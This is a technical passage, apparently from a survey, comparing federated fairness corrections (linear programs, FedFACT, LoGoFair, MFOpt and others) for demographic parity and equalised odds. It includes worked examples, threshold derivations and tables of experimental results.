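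The HM10000 test provides little evidence about protected groups within a community, because the protected group was people over 60 and the communities were age bands. Almost everyone in a given community therefore belonged to the same group, and equal opportunity mostly compared one set of communities with another.

Before anyone applies the correction, they can estimate how much accuracy it will lose by subtracting the program's best accuracy from the uncorrected model's. On Adult and Diabetes, the estimates were within 0.007 of the loss on held-out records. On HM10000 they were always too low, by as much as 0.023. The fairness figures were less reliable. In one run on Diabetes, the slack on equal opportunity was zero but the measured gap was 0.047. This may be partly because the program was built from training records, and partly because some communities had few older African-American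 women.

Implementations of Post-FFL should follow the paper's Algorithm 1, because Proposition 3.2 swaps two variables. In the algorithm, z₀ is the probability of keeping a no and z₁ is the probability of keeping a yes, so p is z₁ and q is 1 − z₀. The proposition instead uses z₀ when the model's answer is yes. Setting both variables to 1 should leave every decision unchanged, but under the proposition's rule it reverses them all, so this setting is a quick test of any implementation.

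### Global and local slacks together

In 2025, Duan and colleagues replaced equal accuracy across communities with local fairness, so that one program contains a global slack and a separate slack for each community. Like Post-FFL, the method can handle more than two classes, such as several possible diagnoses. The program's variables are the *true positives* for each class in every group and community, meaning the share of people in that class whom the classifier labels correctly. With two classes, these are the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate, so equalising them gives equalised odds.

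With more than two classes, the 2025 criterion is weaker than full equalised odds, which requires the whole distribution of answers to match between groups among people with the same true outcome. For example, two groups of cancer patients could have the same chance of a correct diagnosis, but the system could label missed cancers as harmless in one group and as needing more tests in the other. The criterion would not detect that difference.

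The method first considers what any classifier could achieve. Suppose the model gives each person a score for each class, equal to the true probability that the person belongs to that class. A decision rule can multiply each score by a weight for that class and choose the class with the highest result. Raising the weight on cancer, for example, catches more cancers but mislabels more harmless lesions. Each set of weights gives one point, whose coordinates are the true positives for each class, and together the points form a surface.

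This surface generalises the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which for two classes shows the error rates at every cutoff. Duan and colleagues prove that no rule using the same information can get above the surface, and that the region under it is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. Maximising accuracy over this region under the fairness constraints gives the smallest possible loss of accuracy for a given set of slacks.

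Tracing the surface takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of classes, so the method replaces the region with a *simplex* (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). One corner is the model's ordinary rule of choosing the class with the highest score. The other corners are constant rules, one for each class, that assign everyone to that class. The simplex has only a few flat sides, so the problem becomes a linear program again.

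Every point in the simplex corresponds to a lottery in which the community follows the model with some probability and otherwise gives one of the fixed answers. After the server solves the program, each community finds these probabilities by solving a small set of linear equations, which has a unique solution. For two classes, the lottery is equivalent to the familiar correction. The chance of following the model is p − q, the chance of an automatic yes is q, and the chance of an automatic no is 1 − p. In the last row of the worked example, the clinic follows the model for 83.3% of patients in both groups. It automatically refuses the remaining 16.7% of group 0, while in group 1 it automatically refuses 11.7% and refers 5%.

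Because the simplex lies inside the true region, the community can always achieve the solution, but a better one may exist outside the simplex. The program can therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost by enforcing fairness. The theory is about scores, but the linear program uses only the model's final answers, as Post-FFL does, so it can cancel referrals at random but not cancel the weakest ones first. Later methods, including the one Zhang and colleagues propose, use the scores.

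The theory could also be too optimistic because it assumes perfect scores. A real model trained by federated averaging will have worse scores, so the region under its surface will be smaller than the ideal one.

### Results with both slacks

The 2025 experiments enforced only one criterion on each dataset, using the communities described earlier. The protected groups were men and women for Adult and HM10000, and white and non-white people for PublicCoverage, the dataset on public health insurance in the 50 US states.

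The results below are for global and local slacks of 0.01. Gaps are written as average local gap/global gap.

| Data and criterion | Gaps, no correction | Gaps, both slacks | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, both slacks | Accuracy, local only | Accuracy, global only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 0.287 / 0.226 | 0.039 / 0.003 | 84.5% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| PublicCoverage, equal opportunity | 0.103 / 0.062 | 0.041 / 0.001 | 77.8% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
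| HM10000, equalised odds | 0.421 / 0.198 | 0.113 / 0.056 | 75.4% | 69.4% | 69.5% | 74.9% |

With both slacks, the global gap on Adult fell by almost 99%. The figure of about 90% in the paper's text comes from the run with local slacks only.

On Adult and PublicCoverage, adding the second level of fairness barely reduced accuracy once the first was in place. On the skin lesion data, a global slack alone reduced accuracy by half a point, and the local slacks reduced it by about six points. This fits the theory, since the local constraints must hold separately in each of the five age bands.

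The six-point loss on HM10000 removed most of the model's advantage over always giving the most common answer. About two-thirds of the images show ordinary moles, so answering "mole" every time would be right about 67% of the time. The uncorrected model beat this by roughly 8 points, and the corrected one by little more than 2. On Adult, the correction reduced the model's lead over rejecting everyone from 8.5 points to 5.

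The local gaps also stayed well above the program's slack of 0.01, probably because there was too little data. On the skin lesions, the average local gap was 0.113. The dataset has 142 images of vascular lesions, so the validation sets contain about 28, or roughly three for each combination of age band and gender. A single image can change the measured rate by about a third, and the held-out records used to check the result are just as scarce. A network that has promised a gap of at most 0.05 should enforce a tighter slack in the program and then measure the gap on new records, although no choice of slack will help where a community has only three relevant patients.

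Duan and colleagues also compared their correction with four methods that change the training. On Adult, those methods reached accuracies of 77.0% to 79.7% with global gaps of 0.030 to 0.055, while the correction was more accurate and had a smaller global gap. On PublicCoverage, the best of them were as accurate as the correction, at 76.4%. One of these, FairFed, also nearly matched the correction's global gap, at 0.003, but left an average local gap of 0.091.

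None of these experiments enforced demographic parity and equalised odds together. The paper gives a separate program for each criterion. The equalised odds program uses true positives as variables, while the demographic parity program uses the chance of each final answer given the model's answer. For yes-or-no decisions, the latter variables amount to p and q, so the combined program above uses them. They make the extra rows straightforward, but the worked example can't show how much accuracy those rows would lose on real federated data, which remains an open question. An implementer should take the local parity constraint from the program, because the paper's written definition of local demographic parity repeats the formula for equalised odds.

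### How the cost grows as communities diverge

To see how differences between communities affect the drop in accuracy, Duan and colleagues varied the share of women in the five HM10000 communities. The share was 40% everywhere in scenario 1, ranged from 20% to 60% in scenario 2, and ranged from 10% to 90% in scenario 3. They then tightened the slacks from 0.3 to 0.05 and recorded the drop as a percentage of the starting accuracy.

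| Scenario | Share of women in each community | Loss from tightening both slacks | Loss from tightening the global slack, with the local slack already at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% in all five | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 8.1% | 2.5% |

The last column matches the earlier analysis of how local rates combine. When every community has the same group mix, local fairness nearly guarantees global fairness, so the global slack adds no loss. As the mixes diverge, the global slack becomes an additional constraint. The difference in total loss between scenarios 2 and 3 is too small to mean much. The experiment covers one dataset and one criterion.

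In the Post-FFL experiments on Adult, the loss of accuracy didn't rise steadily with the differences between communities either. Accuracy fell by 0.018 when the communities were alike, by 0.110 when they differed completely in gender, and by only 0.038 when they differed in both gender and income. A designer can estimate the loss by solving the linear program on the uploaded counts, but can't predict it from a general sense of how much the communities differ.

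## Adjusting decision thresholds in place of random corrections

The linear program gives everyone in a group who got the same answer from the model the same probability of correction. When the clinic has to cancel 60 of group 0's referrals, it picks them at random, so a patient who is almost certainly ill is as likely to lose a referral as a borderline one. Most models produce a *score*, an estimate of the probability that the person's true outcome is positive, and compare it with 0.5 to decide between yes and no. A clinic that keeps the scores can cancel the referrals with the lowest scores first.

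### What the scores add

This example uses the clinic from the linear program's worked example, with 500 patients in each group, and divides each group's scores into four bands. The bands below are invented, but they add up to the same confusion table as before. In each band, the score matches the share of patients who are ill.

| Group 0 score | Patients | Ill | Group 1 score | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
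| 0.90 | 150 | 135 | 0.90 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 65 | 0.56 | 150 | 84 |
| 0.35 | 100 | 35 | 0.30 | 60 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 15 | 0.05 | 250 | 12 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the clinic refers 250 patients from group 0 and 190 from group 1. Exact demographic parity requires it to close the gap of 60. If it cancels 60 of group 0's referrals at random, 48 of those patients are ill and accuracy falls from 0.800 to 0.764. If it instead cancels 60 referrals from the band at 0.65, 39 of those patients are ill and accuracy falls only to 0.782, so the loss is half as large.

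Scores also help when a clinic would rather add referrals. If it refers 60 more patients in group 1, chosen at random from everyone the model turned down, it reaches about 6 who are ill. If it instead refers the 60 patients with a score of 0.30, it reaches 18.

### Deriving the thresholds

For a patient in group 0 with score s, a referral is correct with probability s and a refusal with probability 1 − s. Referring the patient rather than refusing therefore adds s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. With no fairness constraints, the clinic should refer whenever this is positive, i.e. when s is above 0.5.

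A referral also changes the rates that the slacks limit. Let n, n₁ and n₀ be the shares of all the network's records that belong to the group, its ill members and its healthy members, respectively. On the same scale as its effect on accuracy, one more referral raises the group's selection rate by 1/n, its expected true positive rate by s/n₁ and its expected false positive rate by (1 − s)/n₀.

*Lagrange multipliers* put a price on each of these changes. They are the shadow prices that a linear program's solver reports. Let α be the price on the gap in selection rates, β the price on the gap in true positive rates and γ the price on the gap in false positive rates. Each gap is group 0's rate minus group 1's. A price is positive if group 0's rate is pressing against its upper limit, negative if it is pressing against its lower limit, and zero if there is slack to spare. The net value of the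 referral is then

2s − 1 − [α/n + β × s/n₁ + γ × (1 − s)/n₀]

For a member of group 1, the minus sign before the bracket becomes a plus. Collecting the terms that contain s turns the rule for group 0 into "refer if weight × s ≥ bar", where

weight = 2 − β/n₁ + γ/n₀

bar = 1 + α/n + γ/n₀

If the weight is positive, the clinic refers everyone whose score is at least bar / weight.

The demographic parity multiplier α shifts each group's threshold by a constant because it does not affect the weight on the score. With demographic parity alone, the thresholds are 0.5 + α/(2n) for group 0 and 0.5 − α/(2n) for group 1. In the clinic, n is 0.5 and α is 0.15, so the thresholds are 0.65 and 0.35. Nobody in group 1 scores between 0.35 and 0.5, so only group 0's referrals change. The equalised odds multipliers also affect the weight, so they change how much a higher score counts in a person's favour.

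Local criteria work the same way. Each community has three multipliers of its own and adds the corresponding terms to the weight and the bar, counting only its own members of the group in the shares. The global terms are identical in every community because they depend on the group's shares of the whole network. If scores are accurate everywhere, each group therefore has the same threshold in every community under global criteria alone, and only the local multipliers can make it differ.

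The derivation also works if a missed illness is r times as bad as a needless referral, but the 2 in the weight becomes r + 1 and the unconstrained threshold falls from 0.5 to 1/(r + 1).

### Reversed rules and ties

Under demographic parity alone, the weight is always 2, so a higher score always favours referral. With odds constraints, the weight can turn negative, most easily when a group has few ill members, because β is then divided by a small number. If the weight is negative and the bar positive, nobody in the group gets a referral. If both are negative, the inequality reverses and the clinic refers only people who score below the threshold.

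If n₁ is 0.02, n₀ is 0.18, β is 0.06 and γ is −0.20, the weight is −2.11 and the bar is −0.11, so the rule refers people with scores below about 0.05 and refuses everyone likely to be ill. No clinic should use such a rule. Implementers should check the sign of the weight for every group and community. A negative weight suggests that the slacks are too tight or the counts too small.

A threshold cannot separate people with tied scores. In the clinic, 100 members of group 0 score exactly 0.65 and only 60 of them should lose their referrals, so the clinic still needs a lottery among those 100. In both methods described below, *FedFACT* and *LoGoFair*, Zhang and colleagues assume that no single score is shared by a noticeable fraction of people. They point out that adding a little random noise to the scores guarantees this. The noise still acts as a lottery, but a much narrower one than a draw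 among everyone with the same yes or no decision.

In a harder kind of tie, the weight on the score and the cutoff are both zero for a whole group. Every member is then equally worth referring, so the Lagrange multipliers don't determine whom to refer. This happens when the constraints force a group's decisions to be less informative than its scores would allow.

The clinic has this problem when it sets all its slacks to 0.05. The ceiling on J is then 0.50 in both groups. To reach that ceiling, group 0's true and false positive rates must each be exactly 0.05 below group 1's. The best solution gives group 1 rates of 0.649 and 0.149, so group 0 needs 0.599 and 0.099. At that false positive rate, a threshold in group 0 would give a true positive rate of 0.613, which is too high. The clinic therefore can't use a simple threshold in group 0. For example, it could instead refer everyone at 0.90,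 21 of the 100 patients at 0.65 and 4 of the 100 at 0.35.

| | Group 0 referrals, ill / healthy | Group 1 referrals, ill / healthy | J in each group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 200 / 50 | 120 / 70 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
| Random correction, slacks of 0.05 | 167 / 42 | 108 / 76 | 0.50 | 0.757 |
| Score-based correction, slacks of 0.05 | 150 / 25 | 97 / 52 | 0.50 | 0.770 |

Using the scores cannot raise J here, because the upper limit on J applies to every classifier. Compared with the random correction, using them adds 1.3 points of accuracy by avoiding 41 needless referrals, but it also refers 28 fewer ill patients. A clinic that cares more about missed illness would prefer the random correction, and should change the objective before solving for thresholds.

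The main theorem of each paper states that one threshold per group and community is enough, but the clinic is a counterexample. In the proof for FedFACT, Zhang and colleagues exclude the Lagrange multipliers that put a whole group in a tie, because nearby multipliers give almost the same value of the objective. That is true, but the best multipliers may be the excluded ones, and near them a tiny change can move a group from all yeses to all noes. The problem can also arise with equalised odds alone, if one group's scores are much more informative than the other's, but not with demographic parity alone. An earlier result in the FedFACT paper does cover these cases, by allowing the best rule to be a random mixture of several fixed rules.

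### Dividing the search between server and communities

For any set of Lagrange multipliers, the *dual objective* is the sum of the positive net values across all people, plus each slack times the absolute value of its multiplier. The best multipliers minimise this objective. Because it is convex, a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. A multiplier should grow in size when its gap exceeds the slack and shrink when the gap is within it.

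The objective is a sum with one term per community, and a community's local Lagrange multipliers appear only in its own term. Each community can therefore set its local multipliers without sharing them. The global multipliers appear in every term, so the server holds them and adjusts them using reports from all the communities.

### FedFACT's post-processing, round by round

Zhang and colleagues presented FedFACT at NeurIPS in 2025. It handles any number of possible answers, so it uses confusion matrices in place of separate rates. Each group in each community has a matrix containing the share of people with each combination of true outcome and final answer. The method represents a fairness constraint as a second matrix of coefficients, multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and adds up the products. For demographic parity, the coefficients fill the column for one answer. Equal opportunity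 uses only the entry in that column where the answer is correct, and equalised odds also uses the entries where it is wrong.

The method then builds a reward table for each group and community. It starts with 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, then subtracts the constraint matrices weighted by their Lagrange multipliers. For each person, the community uses the scores to calculate the expected reward of every possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest. With two possible answers, this is the threshold rule derived above.

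The search for the prices starts from a trained model and goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current global prices to every community.
2. Each community holds these fixed and takes several small downhill steps on its local prices, using the scores and group membership of its own records.
3. It works out how its part of the objective would change with each global price, and uploads those slopes.
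4. The server averages the slopes, weighting each community by its share of the records, and takes one downhill step on the global prices. It keeps every price non-negative by using two for each constraint, one per direction, and caps their total.
5. The server sends out the new prices and the next round begins. After the last round, each community builds its payoff tables and applies them to new people.

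Choosing the highest payoff makes the objective non-smooth, which slows the search, so the communities use a smooth approximation to the maximum. Zhang and colleagues cite a convergence rate of 1/√T after T rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. In their tests, fewer than 10 rounds were enough. The theory also assumes that some classifier meets the constraints for any positive slack. This is true because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer always meets them.

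FedFACT's proof also wrongly treats the smoothed objective as convex, which would guarantee that the search finds the best Lagrange multipliers. The approximation is an average that gives more weight to higher scores, and such an average is not convex. For example, suppose there are two answers, one with a score of 0, and the smoothing setting is 0.1, as in the paper. When the other score is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the approximation is 0.176, 0.393 and 0.599. If the function were convex, the middle value could not exceed 0.387, the midpoint of the other two. The search may therefore settle on multipliers that are not the best ones. LoGoFair smooths its objective with a convex logarithmic formula, and a formula of the same kind would repair FedFACT.

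Steps 2 and 3 use the scores instead of the recorded outcomes that the linear program uses. This helps communities with many records that have no outcome yet, although equalised odds still requires an estimate of how many people in each group are positive. However, any errors in the scores carry over to the correction. If the model underestimates illness in one group, the communities can appear to meet the constraint when they don't.

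FedFACT's slack also has a different meaning from the one used so far. Its constraints compare each group with the whole population, and its version of equalised odds averages the deviations in true and false positive rates. With two groups of equal size, a parity slack of 0.05 therefore allows their selection rates to differ by 0.10. If the groups also have equal numbers of positives and identical false positive rates, an odds slack of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.20 in true positive rates. A network that has agreed on gaps between groups needs to convert them before using this method.

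### LoGoFair

The earlier method, LoGoFair, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, handles only yes-or-no decisions with two protected groups. It uses the same kind of Lagrange multipliers, sharing the global ones through a server and keeping the local ones in each community, and it measures gaps directly between the two groups.

LoGoFair sets aside half of the training data to fit the correction. Before the search, it *calibrates* the scores separately for each group, adjusting them to match observed frequencies. This protects against some of the score errors that could undermine the method. In each round, a community updates its local Lagrange multipliers and its copy of the global ones for several steps, then uploads the change in the global multipliers, and the server adds up the changes. The upload is two numbers for demographic parity or four for equalised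 odds. The stated convergence rate is 1/T, and again about 10 rounds were enough in tests.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare FedFACT with LoGoFair experimentally because both methods target the same optimal rule for the same yes-or-no criterion. They expect FedFACT to have lower estimation error because it averages over all of a community's records, while LoGoFair averages within each group. That argument is plausible, but methods with the same target can behave differently on small samples, and a direct test would have been easy to run.

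Implementers of LoGoFair should derive the parity threshold from its general formula, because the explicit version in the appendix omits a factor of one half and the sign that distinguishes the groups. Without that sign, both thresholds would move in the same direction. The printed algorithm also adds the gradient, although it should subtract it to minimise the objective.

### FedFACT's training-time version

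The threshold rule requires each person's group membership at decision time, which may be unlawful in hiring or lending. FedFACT has a second version that uses group membership only during training. This version turns the payoff tables into weights on the training errors, so a mistake counts for more or less depending on the person's group, community and true outcome.

Each community trains both the shared model and a private one. The community's predictions are a weighted average of the two, and the weight shifts towards whichever has the lower loss. The server averages the shared model in the usual way and updates the global Lagrange multipliers in the same round. In theory, the final classifier should be an average of the classifiers from every round, but in practice the most recent one did as well. On Compas, accuracy was 61.17% with one classifier and 61.14% with ten. This version converged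 in under 40 rounds, including the training.

### Results for FedFACT

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on four datasets: Compas (6,172 defendants, by race), Adult (by gender), ENEM (a sample of 100,000 results from Brazil's college entrance exam, by race) and CelebA (photographs of faces, used to detect smiles). Compas had two simulated communities and the others had five each. All the results are averages of five runs, measured on 40% of the records.

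They split the data in two ways. The first is the Dirichlet split, which varies only the group mix and uses a parameter of 0.5 to make the mixes very uneven. The second is a harder and more realistic test, which they call the heterogeneous split. It varies the link between group and outcome across communities. For example, suppose the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common overall and the communities' settings average 0.5. A community with a setting of 0.8 has base rates of 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other, and a community with a setting of 0.2 has the reverse.

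The table shows the results for demographic parity with constraints at both levels. Each cell gives accuracy, the largest local gap and the global gap, in that order. "Linear program" is the 2025 method of Duan and colleagues.

| Data | No correction | Linear program | FedFACT thresholds | FedFACT in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas, Dirichlet | 69.73%, 0.359 / 0.277 | 64.51%, 0.094 / 0.059 | 67.33%, 0.064 / 0.014 | 61.17%, 0.073 / 0.041 |
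| Adult, Dirichlet | 84.52%, 0.231 / 0.177 | 81.09%, 0.059 / 0.026 | 82.74%, 0.027 / 0.013 | 82.04%, 0.040 / 0.001 |
| ENEM, Dirichlet | 72.51%, 0.219 / 0.216 | 69.04%, 0.069 / 0.047 | 71.21%, 0.020 / 0.006 | 68.33%, 0.049 / 0.049 |
| CelebA, Dirichlet | 89.14%, 0.131 / 0.144 | 85.60%, 0.058 / 0.031 | 87.06%, 0.017 / 0.009 | 86.15%, 0.047 / 0.038 |
| Compas, heterogeneous | 69.12%, 0.404 / 0.251 | 63.01%, 0.104 / 0.077 | 64.41%, 0.068 / 0.041 | 61.44%, 0.079 / 0.068 |
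| Adult, heterogeneous | 85.34%, 0.236 / 0.160 | 81.04%, 0.057 / 0.029 | 81.31%, 0.029 / 0.005 | 81.19%, 0.024 / 0.006 |
| ENEM, heterogeneous | 72.36%, 0.307 / 0.182 | 66.90%, 0.072 / 0.020 | 70.91%, 0.021 / 0.007 | 65.57%, 0.018 / 0.004 |
| CelebA, heterogeneous | 89.85%, 0.174 / 0.136 | 86.28%, 0.076 / 0.050 | 87.75%, 0.025 / 0.009 | 86.38%, 0.063 / 0.036 |

In every row, the thresholds were more accurate than the linear program and left smaller gaps at both levels. On Compas with the Dirichlet split, the linear program lost 5.2 points of accuracy and the thresholds lost 2.4. This matches the prediction from the clinic example, though the size of the advantage varies. With the heterogeneous split, the accuracy advantage shrank to 1.4 points on Compas and 0.3 on Adult, but grew from 2.2 to 4.0 on ENEM.

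The training-time version was less accurate than the thresholds throughout. The difference was clearest on Compas and ENEM, and was less than one percentage point on Adult. A designer who is not allowed to use group membership at decision time should expect to lose more accuracy.

Some details of these figures are uncertain. The text gives the slack as 0.01 at both levels, but a sensitivity table lists the same Compas and Adult results under a slack of zero. For Compas with the heterogeneous split, another table reports gaps of about 0.008 at both levels for zero slack, compared with 0.068 and 0.041 in the main results. Differences of a few hundredths between methods on Compas therefore mean little. Loosening both slacks from 0 to 0.04 with the Dirichlet split raised accuracy only from 67.33% to 68.03% on Compas and from 82.74% to 82.81% on Adult, partly because measured gaps do not track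 the slacks closely in small samples.

Zhang and colleagues also built a four-class task from CelebA and a five-class task with four racial groups from ENEM. Unlike with two classes, the thresholds were less effective than the training-time version at enforcing local fairness, because some communities had very few records for each combination of group and class. When the number of communities was varied from 2 to 50, the gaps tended to grow as communities became smaller, and the thresholds' results on Compas fluctuated widely.

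### Results for LoGoFair

LoGoFair's main experiment uses Adult, ENEM and CelebA with five communities and a slack of 0.01 at both levels. It varies only the group mix, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.5 (very uneven), 5 and 100 (nearly even). The table uses the same format as before.

| Data | Dirichlet parameter | No correction | LoGoFair, both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.5 | 83.81%, 0.192 / 0.176 | 82.14%, 0.049 / 0.020 |
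| Adult | 5 | 84.18%, 0.182 / 0.173 | 82.44%, 0.026 / 0.014 |
| Adult | 100 | 84.66%, 0.180 / 0.176 | 82.83%, 0.036 / 0.030 |
| ENEM | 0.5 | 72.66%, 0.203 / 0.195 | 71.09%, 0.028 / 0.015 |
| ENEM | 5 | 72.68%, 0.189 / 0.181 | 70.49%, 0.021 / 0.014 |
| ENEM | 100 | 72.79%, 0.185 / 0.175 | 70.61%, 0.019 / 0.012 |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 89.34%, 0.131 / 0.144 | 87.10%, 0.031 / 0.030 |
| CelebA | 5 | 89.62%, 0.139 / 0.146 | 87.04%, 0.028 / 0.024 |
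| CelebA | 100 | 89.97%, 0.135 / 0.147 | 87.12%, 0.021 / 0.030 |

The correction reduced accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 points and removed most of both gaps. On Adult with a parameter of 0.5, LoGoFair lost 1.7 points and FedFACT lost 1.8 in its own paper. This comparison is only rough because the experiments split the data differently.

Enforcing fairness at only one level, global or local, left a visible gap at the other. On the Adult dataset with the most uneven mix, the largest local gap was 0.089 with only a global constraint and 0.049 with both constraints. The global gap was 0.047 with only a local constraint and 0.020 with both.

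Zhang and colleagues ran equalised odds separately, with a slack of 0.02. On the Adult dataset with the most uneven mix, the largest local gap fell from 0.225 to 0.053 and the global gap from 0.141 to 0.035, while accuracy fell from 83.81% to 83.34%. Demographic parity with the same slack lowered accuracy more, to 82.55%, which is not surprising given how far apart the base rates of women and men are in Adult.

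The sensitivity results for CelebA look unreliable. In six of the nine rows for demographic parity, CelebA's accuracy is exactly 0.16 higher than ENEM's, and several of the gaps are identical to four decimal places. A copying error seems likely, so the results for Adult and ENEM are better evidence of how LoGoFair responds to the slacks.

### Enforcing both criteria with thresholds

Neither paper reports a run that enforces demographic parity and equalised odds together. In FedFACT, Zhang and colleagues define the criteria one at a time and plot a trade-off curve for each. They measure equalised odds only globally because the local groups are small. Their multi-class tests use demographic parity in one run and equal opportunity in another.

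Zhang and colleagues mention that their LoGoFair framework can combine several "nonconflicting" criteria at one level. Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict when base rates differ, but the derivation still allows an implementer to combine relaxed versions of them. The implementer only has to stack the constraints, with three rows for the network and three for each community. In the table, m, m₁ and m₀ are the same shares as n, n₁ and n₀, but count only the group's members in one community.

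| Row | Slack | Effect of one yes on the network's rate | Effect of one yes on the community's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | parity | 1/n | 1/m |
| True positive rate | odds | s/n₁ | s/m₁ |
| False positive rate | odds | (1 − s)/n₀ | (1 − s)/m₀ |

Effects count as positive for group 0 and negative for group 1. There are 3(K + 1) rows for K communities, as in the linear program. Each row has two non-negative multipliers, so the server handles six numbers per round and each community keeps six of its own. Both papers use a single slack for all the rows at one level, but a joint version needs a separate slack for each row. In LoGoFair's appendix, the summary of the global false positive coefficients contains a misprint, and the formula derived just above it is the one to use.

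Enforcing both criteria together would be a harder test than any in the two papers. In the heterogeneous split, J could be at most 0.17 in a community whose two groups have base rates of 0.8 and 0.2, with slacks of 0.05. A joint run would also be more likely to produce whole-group ties, which the search for Lagrange multipliers handles badly.

An implementer can avoid those ties by grouping the scores into bands and using the linear program again. Each band in each group and community gets its own probability of a yes, and the constraints stay linear. With four bands, a network of 50 communities has 400 variables instead of 200, and each community uploads 16 proportions instead of eight. The score-based solution for the clinic with slacks of 0.05 came from this kind of program. The program allows random decisions wherever the constraints require them. Each extra band leaves fewer records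 in every count, so small communities should use only a few.

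## Comparing the correction with other ways to meet both criteria

A linear program or a set of thresholds can enforce demographic parity and equalised odds together, but Duan, Zhang and their colleagues tested their federated corrections on one criterion at a time. Other researchers have enforced several criteria at once on pooled data, and their results give a rough idea of how much accuracy a joint correction loses. A network could also build the fairness constraint into federated training instead of correcting the finished model.

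### MFOpt

In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) designed MFOpt, an early correction for several criteria at once: demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity.

MFOpt sorts people by score into 50 bins of roughly equal size. For each group, it then chooses the probability of moving someone from any bin to any other. It sets these probabilities to minimise the total distance people move while keeping the gaps between groups within the slacks. It also requires each bin to contain at least as large a share of true positives as the bin below it, so that a higher score still means a higher risk.

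The constraints for demographic parity and equalised odds are linear, as in the earlier program. Those for predictive parity and the ordering rule are not, because they compare ratios. Hsu and colleagues rewrote each ratio as a product of two variables and approximated those variables with binary digits. This gives a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Such programs take longer to solve, but the solver can find the best solution and report how far an interim one might be from it. A network that needs only demographic parity and equalised odds, without the ordering rule, can use an ordinary linear program.

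Hsu and colleagues corrected random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on six prediction tasks from US census surveys of western states. They aimed to halve each of the model's gaps, repeated each test 20 times and measured the loss in AUC, not accuracy. These are the results for three of the tasks on held-out records, before and after correction:

| Task | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
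|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8907 / 0.8902 | 0.017 / 0.013 | 0.036 / 0.023 |
| Insurance | 0.7183 / 0.7182 | 0.060 / 0.032 | 0.068 / 0.058 |
| Public coverage | 0.7932 / 0.7924 | 0.030 / 0.020 | 0.040 / 0.024 |

AUC fell by no more than 0.0008 on any of the six tasks. The gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds shrank by 14% to 47%, short of the 50% target.

The losses look tiny partly because MFOpt measures a gap as the largest difference between the groups' shares in any single bin, and each bin holds only about 2% of people. If the shares differ by 0.01 in the same direction in each of the 20 highest bins, a cutoff just below those bins gives selection rates that differ by 0.20. AUC also measures how well a model ranks people, not how good its decisions are. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a clinic would lose on its yes-or-no referrals.

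### Choosing the error rates first

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, measure gaps in yes-or-no decisions, as the slacks here do. Their method has three steps:

1. For each group, plot the true and false positive rates at every cutoff, and keep the outer edge of the curve.
2. Use a linear program to choose one point for each group, on or below that edge, with the fewest errors that the slacks allow.
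3. Build a decision rule for each group that reaches its point. On the edge, a cutoff or a random mix of two neighbouring cutoffs is enough. Below the edge, the rule also has to change some answers at random, and the method picks the cutoffs that need the fewest changes.

Demographic parity and equalised odds need only one linear program in step 2. For predictive parity, the method tries 1,000 target values for positive predictive value (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and solves a linear program for each.

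Step 3 handles whole-group ties, which a simple threshold cannot. In the clinic with slacks of 0.05, group 0 would get an ordinary cutoff, with a lottery among the patients tied at 0.65. Only three or four more referrals would be made regardless of score, picked at random from the rest.

Jiang and Dobriban tested the method on Compas, with two racial groups, and on census income data for 1.66 million people, grouped either by sex or into five racial groups. They enforced demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, each with a slack of 0.05, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared it with MFOpt, an older method by Celis and colleagues, and with a correction by Xian and Zhao that enforces a single criterion, shown in the last two columns of the table. Each cell gives accuracy, then the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate.

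| Data | No correction | All three criteria | Demographic parity only | Equalised odds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 0.68, 0.28 / 0.27 / 0.19 | 0.61, 0.05 / 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.67, 0.06 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.67, 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.04 |
| Income, by sex | 0.79, 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.75, 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.78, 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.78, 0.10 / 0.03 / 0.03 |
| Income, five racial groups | 0.79, 0.25 / 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.69, 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.78, 0.06 / 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.78, 0.12 / 0.06 / 0.06 |

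Enforcing all three criteria lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points, but predictive parity seems to cause much of that loss. On income by sex, correcting for demographic parity alone also brought both error-rate gaps under 0.05, so a classifier can meet both criteria there while losing about one point. Predictive parity accounts for the other three. The result on Compas is almost as clear. With five racial groups, the single-criterion corrections left at least one gap above 0.05, so the loss from enforcing both criteria is between 1 and 10 points.

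The two criteria conflict mildly on Compas. With slacks of 0.05, its base-rate gap limits J to 0.76, while a model that is right 68% of the time on fairly balanced outcomes has a J of about 0.36. Meeting both criteria would reduce performance far more on Adult by marital status, where the limit is 0.26, or in a community with a base-rate gap similar to Adult's.

Jiang and Dobriban also solved their program on the test records, which gives the highest accuracy that any correction of the same model could reach. This maximum was 0.62 on Compas, and 0.75 and 0.69 on the income data. Their method's accuracy was at most one percentage point lower, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy comes from the constraints rather than the way the method applies them. Step 3 changed only 2% to 6% of decisions at random.

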